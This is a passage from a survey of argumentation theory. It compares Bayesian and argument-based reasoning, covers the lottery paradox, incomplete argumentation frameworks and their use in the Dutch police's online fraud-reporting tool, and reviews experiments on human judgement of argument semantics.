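Bayesian networks can also handle reasons that depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. As Prakken observes, accrual then needs no separate rule, because the table shows whether two reasons together make a conclusion more probable than either does alone. The table can also represent cases where they make it less probable, such as when two witnesses agree only if they are lying.

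The bridge case shows what the argument scores miss. Suppose that, after reading the bulletin, the traveller thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.6. Before hearing the driver's report, the traveller also thinks the driver was at the other crossing with probability 0.8. The driver describes accurately whichever crossing it was, and the other crossing is closed with probability *c*, whatever the state of the bridge. After the driver says "closed", Bayes' theorem gives:

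P(the bridge is open) = (0.6 × 0.8c) / (0.6 × 0.8c + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8c)) = 6c / (1 + 10c)

The bridge is open with probability 0.54 if the other crossing is closed nine days in ten, but only 0.30 if that crossing is closed one day in ten. In the second case, a report of a closure is evidence that the driver was at the bridge, and the probability that the driver was at the other crossing falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Argument B′ refers to this connection, but no score in the graph depends on how often the other crossing is closed.

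A probability also has a testable meaning. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Nobody has shown anything like this for a score of 0.516, and the formulas give no reason to expect it. Tammet makes a similar point about GK, whose results measure the support available in the database, not the probability that a claim is true.

This difference matters for decisions. If a detour adds an hour to the journey and arriving at a closed bridge adds three, the traveller should try the bridge only if the probability that it is closed is below one third. The traveller cannot apply this threshold to a score that has not been calibrated as a probability.

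### Replies to the objection

The oldest reply is that the probabilities are often missing, which Fox and colleagues gave as one reason for interest in non-numerical methods. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and few doctors could supply them. The noisy-OR, a Bayesian shortcut, needs only one number for each cause. But it assumes that the causes operate independently, and its formula is Bernoulli's rule.

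This weakens the reply for gradual semantics. Someone who uses DF-QuAD on a tree gets the same numbers as someone who assumes that the arguments are independent, so an unstated assumption has replaced the missing information. The reply works better for Dung's extensions and the verbal grades, which need no numbers. Prakken is similarly modest about accrual, which he describes as part of "quick-and-dirty" reasoning by people with limited resources. He allows that more precise knowledge may call for a more sophisticated model.

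Pollock goes further and argues that degrees of justification cannot be probabilities. Every necessary truth has a probability of 1, so if justification worked the same way, mathematicians would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pollock considers this objection decisive. It does show that a limited reasoner's justification depends on the arguments the reasoner has found, but it does not show that any particular formula for scoring arguments is right. It also hardly matters for a question about a bridge, where the difficulty is a lack of information rather than proofs.

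A more practical advantage is that the traveller can trace DF-QuAD's score back to the three base strengths and see how much each one matters. Raising the base strength of C by 0.1 raises the score of A by 0.042, while raising that of B by 0.1 lowers it by 0.012. Yin and colleagues use this kind of sensitivity analysis to help people contest a result. They attach a weight to each attack and support, calculate how much each weight affects the conclusion, and adjust the weights until the conclusion reaches a chosen strength. This could help a user find the step they disagree with, but because the method starts from the desired strength, it could equally help them reach whatever answer they wanted. A Bayesian network allows the same analysis, though a large probability table is harder to discuss than a list of reasons.

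Another reply concerns higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* (Straßer and Michajlova, 2023) gives the example of a conference that will be hybrid if there is a wave of COVID in the autumn. Experts put the probability of a wave at 0.7. If there is no wave, a committee will decide, and nobody knows which way. The probability that the conference will be hybrid is therefore between 0.7 and 1. A second conference will be hybrid if and only if there is a wave, so the probability that it will be hybrid is exactly 0.7. The argument for a hybrid conference uses the same premise in both cases, but Straßer and Michajlova consider it stronger in the first.

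People treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, while the probability of drawing a yellow one could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. More people are willing to bet on red than on yellow. Straßer and Michajlova represent such cases with a set of probability functions and measure an argument's support by the lowest probability that any function in the set assigns to its premises.

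This is a good objection to insisting on a single number, but DF-QuAD also produces one. Bayesians who accept imprecise probabilities can use the same sets of functions. The argument-based method adds a way to choose a consistent set of conclusions from those sets.

### Translating between arguments and probabilities

A modeller can imitate a probability table with rules by writing one rule for each combination of reasons and ranking the rules, but Prakken shows that exceptions then become awkward to handle. Suppose Andy and Bob both testify to the same fact, and a special rule for two witnesses replaces the single-witness rule. If Bob proves unreliable, an exception to the single-witness rule has no effect, because that rule no longer applies. The modeller has to repeat the exception for every combination that includes Bob. People in an actual dispute would simply discuss Bob's reliability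 and then leave him out.

Translating in the other direction requires information that the arguments do not contain. Scoring the bridge graph took only three numbers, but the Bayesian calculation also needed the probability that the other crossing is closed and assumptions about what the driver would say in each situation.

Some simple cases do carry over unchanged. Tammet compares GK with ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with probabilities. If Tweety is a bird with probability 0.8 and a bird flies with probability 0.9, both give 0.72 for the claim that Tweety flies. They differ when there is evidence for and against a premise. Suppose the evidence that some animal is a bird has strength 0.5, and so does the evidence that it isn't. A plain ProbLog program multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 and gives 0.45 for the claim that the animal flies. GK first cancels out the evidence about the premise,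 so the claim that the animal flies receives no support. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a user has to know what each result measures before comparing them.

### The lottery paradox

A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets is a useful test because all the probabilities are known and only combining them is difficult. Someone who believes every claim with a probability above 0.99 will believe that each ticket will lose and that one of them will win, which is a contradiction. Raising the threshold does not help, because the same contradiction arises in a larger lottery. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this paradox in 1961.

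The epistemic approach uses a threshold of 0.5, so a lottery with three tickets is enough to produce inconsistent beliefs. Each ticket loses with probability 2/3, so a reasoner believes all three arguments that a particular ticket will lose, even though one ticket must win. Coherence does not prevent this, because the argument that tickets 1 and 2 will lose, and therefore ticket 3 will win, has probability 1/3. Added to the 2/3 probability of the argument that ticket 3 will lose, this makes exactly 1, the most that coherence allows. Straßer and Michajlova object to selecting arguments by a threshold because it can produce inconsistent conclusions, and prefer to select them with Dung's semantics.

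Gradual scores have a different problem with the 1,000 tickets. The argument that ticket 1 will lose has a base strength of 0.999. Its attacker is the argument that all the other tickets will lose, so ticket 1 must win. Multiplying the strengths of the attacker's 999 premises gives it a strength of about 0.37, and a one-way attack under DF-QuAD then lowers the score of "ticket 1 will lose" to 0.63. Using the strength of the weakest premise instead lowers the score to 0.001. The correct probability is 0.999. Both calculations fail because they ignore that exactly one ticket must win, which makes the tickets' outcomes depend on each other.

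Pollock's collective defeat, which rejects every conclusion about a particular ticket, also handles another puzzle from the 2001 paper. Suppose we know about the lottery only from a newspaper. If all the tickets lose, the newspaper's description was wrong, so the arguments that each ticket will lose might combine to discredit the report they depend on. But every consistent way of assigning defeat defeats at least one of those arguments, so the combined argument always fails and we can still accept the report. However, collective defeat leaves a ticket holder with no opinion about a ticket that is almost certain to lose.

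The Bayesian assigns probability 0.999 to each ticket losing and probability 0 to all of them losing. This is the best answer for someone deciding whether to buy a ticket. It avoids the paradox because the Bayesian never goes from a high probability to outright belief, so it does not help someone who has to write a consistent list of findings.

Pollock also uses lotteries to argue that a weaker counterargument can reduce the strength of a conclusion without defeating it. In one lottery, ticket 1 wins with probability one in a million, and nine other tickets share the rest of the probability equally. In another, ticket 1 has the same chance, but there are 9,999 other tickets. (Pollock gives each of these a probability of 0.000011, which would leave most of the total unassigned. It should be about 0.0001.) We can conclude in both lotteries that ticket 1 will lose, but Pollock finds this less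 well justified in the larger one, because the arguments that the other tickets will lose are much stronger there. Pollock therefore subtracts the strength of the counterargument from that of the argument, with zero as the minimum. Wei and Prakken found possibly counterintuitive consequences in a later version of the theory and proposed a modified definition.

The probabilistic answer is more convincing here because ticket 1 has the same one-in-a-million chance in both lotteries, so anyone offered a bet on it should accept the same odds in each.

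## Deciding when arguments or attacks may be missing

So far the traveller has had all the arguments but doubted some of their premises. Now suppose the traveller has read the bulletin and met the driver, but has not yet asked at the next petrol station whether the driver was at another crossing. The answer may or may not supply argument C, so the traveller does not know what the graph looks like. A reasoner can still work out which verdicts are possible and which question to ask next, even without the probabilities that the constellations approach requires.

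### Incomplete frameworks and their completions

Claudette Cayrol, Caroline Devred and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex introduced graphs with uncertain parts in 2007. Such a graph is now called an incomplete argumentation framework, and it consists of four sets:

- AR: arguments that certainly exist.
- AR?: arguments that may exist.
- att: attacks that certainly hold whenever both of their arguments exist.
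- att?: attacks that may fail to hold even then.

The last set applies, for example, when the traveller knows that the driver visited another crossing today but doesn't know whether the report was about that visit. The argument from the visit then exists, but its attack on B is uncertain.

A completion is an ordinary Dung graph that settles every uncertainty. It contains all the certain arguments (AR) and any subset of the uncertain ones (AR?). It also contains all the certain attacks between those arguments and any subset of the uncertain ones. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) points out that *n* uncertain elements give at most 2ⁿ completions. There can be fewer, because an uncertain attack can occur only if both its arguments are present.

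In the bridge chain with C uncertain, AR = {A, B}, AR? = {C}, B certainly attacks A, and C certainly attacks B if it exists. This gives two completions:

| Completion | Grounded extension | "The bridge is open" |
|---|---|---|
| without C | {B} | rejected |
| with C | {A, C} | accepted |

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. A and B are therefore both possibly but not necessarily accepted.

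Under semantics that allow several extensions, possible and necessary acceptance each have a credulous and a sceptical version. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) lists all four. For example, an argument is necessarily credulously accepted if every completion has an extension that contains it, and possibly sceptically accepted if there is a completion whose extensions all contain it.

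### When to stop and what to ask

An argument is stable if it has the same status (in, out or undecided) in every completion. Necessary acceptance is the special case in which the argument is always in. Once an argument is stable, settling the remaining uncertainties cannot change its status, so there is no reason to ask about them. Mailly and Rossit suggest also using stability in automated negotiation, where a program could stop bargaining and accept an offer once further information could not change the decision.

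If the argument is not stable, some of the uncertain items are relevant to it and others may not be. Odekerken, Borg and Bex define relevance in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* using partial completions, which settle only some of the uncertainties. An item is relevant to a status if settling it is part of a smallest set of answers that makes the argument stable with that status. They prove that a simpler test is equivalent, namely that an item is relevant exactly when there is a completion in which adding or removing that item alone changes whether the argument has that status.

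To see how this works, add the second driver whom the traveller has not met:

- D: The bridge is closed, because a second driver has just been turned back at it.

Suppose that D, if it exists, is stronger than A and has no attackers. With both C and D uncertain, there are four completions:

| C exists? | D exists? | A |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | out |
| yes | no | in |
| no | yes | out |
| yes | yes | out |

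Both C and D are relevant. When neither is present, adding C changes A from out to in, and then adding D changes it back to out. To accept A permanently, the traveller has to find that C exists and D does not. Finding either that C is absent or that D exists is enough to reject A permanently.

This leads to a procedure, which Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, proposes for programs that help people make decisions:

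1. Check whether the argument is stable. If it is, report the verdict and stop.
2. Otherwise, list the relevant items.
3. Ask about one of them.
4. Update the graph with the answer and return to the first step.

The list has to be recomputed after each answer because an answer can change what is relevant. If the petrol station attendant confirms that the driver was elsewhere, a further objection to the driver's report no longer matters, although it might have mattered before.

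Relevance does not determine the best order of questions. The traveller can ask first about the second driver and stop if there is one, or ask first about the other crossing and stop if the driver was not there. Either order takes one question if the first answer settles the matter and two otherwise. If the chance that D exists is 0.3 and the chance that C does not is 0.2, asking about D first takes 1.7 questions on average and asking about C first takes 1.8. A traveller without such figures might start with the question that is easier to get answered. Odekerken leaves the ranking of relevant questions to future work.

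An analyst may also want to check a whole set of arguments instead of a single one. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends the concept of relevance to checking whether a given set is an extension.

### From missing arguments to missing facts

People answer questions with facts, and one fact can create several arguments at once. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues therefore study stability and relevance in ASPIC+ in their paper *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. The modeller lists "queryables", statements that the reasoner may later learn to be true. A completion consists of the known facts, a consistent selection of queryables, and all the arguments that can be built from them.

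In an example from Odekerken's thesis, a web shop is suspect if it pretends to be old but registered recently, or if it has few reviews when one would expect many. One would expect many reviews if the shop has a page on the review site Trustpilot, unless it registered recently. An investigator knows that a shop pretends to be old, has a Trustpilot page and has few reviews, but does not know when it registered. The shop is suspect under the first rule if it registered recently and under the second if it did not. The conclusion is therefore stable even though neither argument for it is. A program that looked only for a stable argument would ask for the registration date unnecessarily.

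The abstract version can also treat an impossible combination as possible. In another of Odekerken's examples, someone planning a long journey on a weekday in April can go by train if the trains are running, and would normally cycle if there is no snow. Trains normally run on weekdays, and it does not normally snow in April, but snow normally stops the trains. The arguments for the train and the bicycle are equally strong. The person must decide whether to wait for the weather forecast before buying a train ticket.

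The forecast cannot decide in favour of the train, because the tie remains if it is not snowing and the trains do not run if it is. But an abstract framework treats "it is snowing" and "it is snowing, so the trains are not running" as separate uncertain arguments. One of its completions contains only the first, which defeats the argument for cycling. Nothing in that completion defeats the argument for the train, even though snow stops the trains, so the forecast looks relevant. This supports Prakken and de Winter's objection to graphs that have no worked-out arguments behind them.

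### Online fraud reports in the Netherlands

The Dutch police have used this method since September 2019 to help people report online trade fraud. Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, an article on the launch, quotes a police official who said the police received 42,000 such reports a year. In about 10,000 cases, an officer studied the report and found no crime. During a heatwave, for instance, dozens of people reported a web shop that could not deliver air conditioners because its supplier in China had let it down. The shop had breached its contracts but had not intended to deceive anyone. Other reports left out essential facts, so analysts had to contact the people who had filed them.

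The system's 43 rules come from domain experts and the public prosecution service, and are built around the article of the Dutch criminal code that defines fraud. In a simplified version of the central rule, someone is presumably a victim of fraud if they paid, received nothing and were the target of a deceptive trick. Other rules connect such legal terms to facts that an ordinary person can confirm or deny, such as having received a fake tracking code. The system can ask about 15 facts, and it evaluates seven possible outcomes, including accepting the report, consulting a human expert and treating the matter as a civil case.

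A report goes through the following steps:

1. The user describes what happened in their own words.
2. The program searches the text for known patterns, extracts facts such as "the complainant paid", and lets the user correct them.
3. It checks whether all seven outcomes are stable under grounded semantics.
4. If they are not, it finds the facts that are still relevant and asks about the one with the highest priority in a fixed order.
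5. When all the outcomes are stable, it gives its advice, with an explanation when it advises against filing a report.

Each of the 15 facts can be confirmed, denied or unknown, which would allow 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 states of information. Some facts exclude each other, which reduces the number to 5,443,200. For example, someone who never ordered a package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery.

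The developers had also tried to predict the advice directly with machine learning. The results were unsatisfactory because the predictions ignored what was missing from the initial text and were hard to explain. There was also no good training data, since analysts had often lacked the time to ask all the relevant questions.

Odekerken reports that checking stability took 1.7 milliseconds on average in 160,000 simulated states, which is too fast for users to notice. People had used the system more than 300,000 times by 2024, and those who answered a poll shown immediately after use rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average. The system's advice agreed with the analyst's decision for about 85% of the reports that people went on to submit. Some disagreements arose because the analyst decided later and knew more, for example that the police had since classified a shop as fraudulent.

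The 85% is encouraging, but it covers only submitted reports, so it leaves out victims who gave up after the system wrongly discouraged them. Before the launch, roughly 76% of reports turned out to involve a crime, but the two figures are not comparable because the advice changes who files a report.

A mistake has limited consequences because the advice is not binding. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, a Dutch government page last updated in November 2025, users can always file a report, and the police process every report regardless of the advice. Filing may take slightly longer, but the police have fewer questions afterwards. The page gives no figures for the time saved.

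### The cost of checking every completion

Twenty uncertain items can give more than a million completions, so a program cannot always check them one by one. The table below gives results from *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* for the status "accepted". Σ₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and Σ₃ᵖ is one level above that. The stable semantics in the table is Dung's and is unrelated to the stability of a verdict.

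| Rule of acceptance | Accepted in one given graph? | Accepted in every completion? | Is an item relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred, in some extension | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Preferred, in every extension | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Stable, in some extension | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
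| Stable, in every extension | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For grounded semantics, deciding whether an item is relevant is in NP because a single completion can prove relevance, and a program can quickly compute the verdict in that completion with and without the item. Similarly, one completion with a different verdict proves that an argument is not stable.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension of every completion has the same complexity as deciding whether it belongs to every preferred extension of a single graph. A counterexample for a single graph is a preferred extension without the argument, and a counterexample for an incomplete framework is a completion together with such an extension.

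In ASPIC+ with grounded semantics, stability remains coNP-complete, but relevance rises from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Odekerken attributes the increase to the requirement that the facts in each completion be consistent.

In practice, these problems are often manageable. Odekerken's thesis, *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, describes algorithms that find relevant items in abstract graphs using answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules for what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. A preliminary step removes every argument with no path of attacks to the argument of interest. With this step, the program found all the relevant items within a minute in 89 of 100 cases under grounded semantics, on random graphs with 250 arguments and 375 attacks, compared with 84 without it. Checking stability took about seven milliseconds.

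The police system uses an approximation because the exact method for ASPIC+ did not exist when the developers built the system in 2018 and 2019. The approximation never labels an unstable conclusion as stable, but it can miss a stable one. This error may lead to an unnecessary question, but not to a premature verdict. In tests on random rule sets, the approximation mislabelled 69 of 117,521 stable statements.

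The exact method was later found to be faster than the approximation as well, taking 0.10 seconds against 0.32 for rule sets with 1,000 statements. One likely reason is that its solver is highly optimised, while the approximation runs in Python, a slower language. The exact method took 54 seconds when it also had to account for priorities between rules.

Finding relevant facts is harder. With the police rules, the exact method took about 0.15 seconds. With random rule sets of 100 statements, it finished within a minute in only 58 of 100 cases, and in 11 of 100 with priorities. The method is fast enough for a questionnaire about one type of crime, but may be too slow for a large body of law.

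### Uncertain priorities

The police rules all have equal priority, but in other cases a reasoner may know every argument without knowing which is stronger. The reasoner is then also unsure which attacks succeed. The bridge case shows why uncertain attacks alone are not enough to represent uncertainty about strength.

Restore B′, the argument that the driver was not at another crossing because the report concerns this bridge. Suppose the traveller knows that B defeats A, but not whether C's premise is more certain than the driver's. Three attacks depend on the answer:

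| Which premise is more certain? | Attacks that succeed | A |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was at another crossing | C on B, C on B′ | in |
| The report concerns this bridge | B′ on C | out |
| Neither | all three | undecided |

Three independent uncertain attacks would give eight completions. In one of the five extra completions, all three attacks fail, and the traveller accepts both that the driver was at another crossing and that the driver was not.

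*Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* turns this into a general comparison. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every set of completions that the other can, ignoring the names of the arguments. By this standard, neither uncertain priorities nor uncertain attacks can replace the other. When two arguments have contradictory conclusions, uncertainty about their strength can leave open which attack succeeds, but at least one always does. Uncertain attacks cannot guarantee this, because both could be missing. However, an uncertain attack can represent an argument that may or may not attack itself, which priorities cannot do because no argument is weaker than itself.

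Adding dependencies between attacks removes the difficulty. A dependency is a condition that every completion must satisfy, such as "at least one of these two attacks succeeds" or "if this attack succeeds, so does that one". Unrestricted dependencies can describe any finite set of completions that share the same arguments, including every set that uncertain priorities produce.

The paper conjectures that two simple kinds of dependency suffice: that at least one of two opposite attacks succeeds, and that one attack succeeds if another does. Both kinds link only two attacks at a time, and this makes it possible to construct a counterexample. Suppose the bulletin says that the bridge is open, so the bus will run, and a webcam also shows it open, so the café on the far side will have customers. Together, these support an argument for a day trip. The driver's report of a closure attacks the day-trip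 argument at two points, where it relies on the bulletin and where it relies on the webcam, and defeats it if either attack succeeds. If the traveller does not know whether the driver is weaker than the bulletin, or than the webcam, there are four completions:

| Driver defeats the bulletin's argument | Driver defeats the webcam's argument | Driver defeats the day-trip argument |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
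| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

The impossible combination is "no, no, yes". Any two of its entries occur together in one of the four rows, so a condition on only two attacks cannot exclude it without also excluding a genuine completion. The conjecture is therefore false for priorities as the paper defines them. Excluding only the impossible combination requires a dependency that links all three attacks, namely that if the driver defeats the day-trip argument, the driver also defeats at least one of the two arguments it relies on.

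Uncertain rules and premises affect which arguments exist. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* shows that in ASPIC+ both can express everything that independent uncertain arguments can, and more. Uncertain rules are strictly more expressive than uncertain premises. Both are less expressive than uncertain arguments with unrestricted dependencies, and dependencies of the form "if these arguments exist, so does one of those" are enough to represent uncertain rules and premises. In the train example, such a dependency would ensure that the argument that the trains have stopped is present whenever it is snowing.

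### Gaps that nobody has listed

Stability depends on the list of things that may be missing. Suppose the traveller has confirmed C and ruled out D. "The bridge is open" is now stable, but a tree may have fallen across the road since the bulletin came out. If the list has no argument about trees, the procedure will not check for a fallen tree.

The fraud system had a gap of this kind. Its rules at first covered only completed fraud, so if someone had noticed the deception in time and not paid, the verdict was stable, meaning that no further question could change it. The police later extended the rules to cover such cases as attempted fraud.

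Extending the rules was also difficult. The police normally expect someone to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting fraud, so not having waited is a reason to reject a report. The experts found it hard to say whether not having waited should also count against a report of attempted fraud. The developers asked them to decide sample cases and built a display showing how each added fact changed the conclusions. These methods can reveal a missing exception, but only if someone thinks of a case where the exception matters.

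Representing unforeseen objections with a placeholder, an uncertain argument that attacks A for some unknown reason, would mean that A is never necessarily accepted. Since nobody can check whether an unspecified objection exists, the traveller could never stop asking. Adding a placeholder against every argument would make every acceptance provisional without giving the traveller any useful question to ask.

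Errors can also come from the items marked as certain. In the ASPIC+ version, new answers add to the known facts and never remove any. A user who remembers only later that the payment bounced can therefore overturn a stable verdict. The police reduce both risks by having people assess the reports, whatever the system advises. A traveller has no such backup, but can keep watching the road and treat "stable" as meaning only that none of the listed questions is worth asking.

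## Checking the rules against human judgement

Supporters of a semantics usually defend it with examples whose right answer they consider obvious. Horty reported, without a formal survey, that most people who heard the inheritance example were suspicious of the floating conclusion. Since 2010, several research groups have given such examples to people with no training in argumentation and recorded what they accept.

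### How far a defended argument recovers

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. The participants worked through six sets of three arguments, including this one:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
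- B: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true"), first with A alone, then with B added, and finally with all three arguments. Average confidence fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B was added, then rose to 5.2 with C, recovering about 63% of the drop. The remaining gap was statistically significant. Dung's semantics accept A at both the first and last stages, so none of them predicts this gap.

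The gradual formulas predict a partial recovery. In the bridge chain, C restores 32% of what B takes from A's score under the weighted h-categoriser, 53% under quadratic energy and 80% under DF-QuAD. These percentages depend on the base strengths, so the experiment does not favour one formula over the others.

A second experiment, with 47 people, tested cases in which two defenders contradict each other:

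- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

In floating reinstatement, B attacks A, C and D both attack B, and C and D attack each other. Grounded semantics accepts none of the four arguments, while both preferred extensions contain A. Rahwan and colleagues showed one group of participants both defenders and the other group only one. A recovered in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. The recovery also did not depend on whether a participant considered one defender better. This supports preferred over grounded semantics, although an experiment with 47 people could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups.

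### Which semantics comes closest

A rating of 5.2 out of 7 is hard to compare with a theory in which each argument is simply "accepted", "rejected" or "undecided". In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) therefore asked 130 students in Luxembourg to choose one of those three answers for each argument. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then answered alone again. Cramer and Guillaume used only the final answers, because group discussion improves people's performance on logic puzzles.

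For floating reinstatement, different semantics give different results for the defended argument and its attacker. When the topic was scientific, preferred semantics and CF2, which evaluates a graph one strongly connected component at a time, predicted all of people's answers about these two arguments, while grounded semantics predicted none. When the topic was a news report, preferred semantics and CF2 predicted 67.5% of the answers and grounded semantics predicted 27.5%.

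The scientific example may exaggerate the difference. An encyclopaedia says amylase is an enzyme, and a later study by Smith and others says it is not. Two further studies, from Harvard and Oxford, correct mistakes in Smith's study but disagree about whether the enzyme is biologically active. A reader could separate the claim that Smith made mistakes from the claim about activity. Nothing attacks the first claim, so even grounded semantics would then reject Smith's study and accept the encyclopaedia.

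In a harder graph, three arguments attacked one another in a ring, and all three also attacked the argument that attacked A. CF2 accepts A, while grounded and preferred semantics leave it undecided. CF2 predicted 56% of the answers about A and its attacker, compared with 12% for the other two. The remaining 32% matched none of the three semantics. Only 25 students saw this graph, and they saw only one version of it.

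A year later, Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, gave 61 students a made-up story so that they could not rely on what they already knew. The students imagined looking for buried treasure on an island where some islanders lie. For instance, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. Greg's argument attacks Hans's, but not the other way round. The treasure claims do not conflict, because the island may have several treasures.

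The story produced twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each, 60 in all. Each student judged six of the graphs, with a drawing beside the text, and again discussed them in a group before giving final answers. The table shows the percentage of final answers that each semantics predicted. Stage2 works like CF2 but applies stage semantics within each component.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 "coherent" students | 27 "non-grounded" students |
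|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 74.97 | 82.79 | 73.09 |
| CF2 | 75.46 | 82.24 | 79.75 |
| Preferred | 68.42 | 75.17 | 73.70 |
| Stage2 | 68.36 | 74.22 | 74.94 |
| Semi-stable | 62.84 | 68.10 | 65.80 |
| Stage | 62.79 | 67.14 | 67.04 |

Students counted as "coherent" if more than 80% of their answers followed the rules common to all six semantics, such as rejecting an argument if one accepts an argument that attacks it. Grounded semantics and CF2 matched human judgement better than the rest, with no significant difference between the two.

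The near-tie combines students who used two different strategies. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who chose "undecided" whenever in doubt would agree with it most of the time. Twenty-two of the coherent students never gave a coherent answer that departed from grounded semantics. The other 27 did so at least once, and CF2 predicted their answers best. Grounded semantics scored lower in this group partly because the researchers selected these students for departing from it. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is more reliable because it also appears in the full sample.

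CF2 did worse than some of its rivals on only two arguments, both in a graph with a ring of six. In such a ring, preferred semantics gives two extensions, each containing three alternating arguments. CF2 also allows three extensions that each contain just two opposite arguments, and most of the 27 students did not seem to reason that way.

Grounded semantics did badly in 2018 but tied for first place in 2019. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the larger graphs and the unfamiliar story made the task harder, so more students took the easy option of answering "undecided". They have not tested this explanation. The training may also have contributed, since students were told in one of its three examples to answer "undecided" for two islanders who accuse each other.

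### Readers who see different graphs

The researchers in the Dubai experiments assumed that participants saw the intended attacks, while Cramer and Guillaume ran pilot studies to check this before their 2018 experiment. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) asked people to identify attacks and supporting relations themselves. They collected 80 responses from 69 people online, 40 for each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. At each of five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement, explained their ratings, and said whether each statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones.

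The first dialogue begins with someone saying that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The reply is that staff are often exposed to the virus, so it would be good for them to have the shots. At this step, 18 of the 40 participants marked the reply as an attack and 18 as support. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion, since most participants later marked the reply as an attack. But at the last step, only 30% identified all the attacks the researchers had intended.

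Some of the differences were reasonable. In the second dialogue, one speaker says the vaccine contains only the virus, stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. The other says it contains thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The researchers intended this as an attack, but a participant who thinks thimerosal is a stabiliser could see it as support.

Participants also saw many supporting relations. Dung's notion of defence, in which one argument supports another by attacking its attacker, accounts for only some of these. In the first dialogue, one statement is that masks give enough protection, and another is that the vaccine causes flu. Neither defends the other in the intended graph, yet 44% of the answers marked the second as supporting the first, presumably because both count against vaccinating staff.

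The agreement ratings used more levels than "accept", "reject" and "undecided", and participants relied on personal knowledge not in the dialogue. New, correct information did not always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter see this as evidence that models should represent support, degrees of belief and uncertainty about which graph another person has in mind. They describe the study as exploratory.

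### Counting preferred extensions

In *Enumerating preferred extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren (2018) examined whether people believe a conclusion more when more preferred extensions contain it. They recruited 420 people in the United States through an online service. In one task, participants read that Joe belongs to a political party, has had a job offer from a labour union, and was not at the union's office last week. They also read rules, including that a party member could be a Democrat and that a party member could be a Republican.

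The task then listed the three preferred extensions as "possible worlds". Joe is a Democrat in two of them and a Republican in one. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to believe he is a Republican.

Across all scenarios, belief increased with the share of extensions that contained the conclusion, with a rank correlation of 0.288. When the researchers presented the same shares as frequencies of messages, the correlation was 0.280, not significantly different. People therefore seem to treat extensions much as they treat probabilities. However, a correlation of 0.288 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

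In another set of tasks, the conclusions included a percentage, such as "there is a 90% chance that Joe is a Republican". The share of extensions alone did not correlate significantly with belief, but the share multiplied by the percentage did, with a correlation of 0.293.

The example of Joe also shows why counting extensions is a doubtful guide. The rules give equally good reasons for thinking that Joe is a Democrat and that he is a Republican. He is a Democrat in two extensions only because being a Democrat leaves open whether he works for the union, whereas being a Republican settles that question. Counting therefore makes one party twice as credible without any extra evidence. Participants were also given the list of worlds, so the experiment does not show that people count extensions on their own.

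### Whether a drawing helps

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) asked 98 master's students in Belgrade to rate the strength of arguments from 1 to 4 (*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*). All of them first took a short tutorial on arguments, attacks and graphs. Then 57 saw the text and a drawing of the graph in each task, while 41 saw only the text. The table shows how often their ratings followed five principles, as average percentages.

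| Principle | Text only | Text and drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated arguments do not change a ranking | 73.1 | 88.8 |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph are equally strong | 71.5 | 91.4 |
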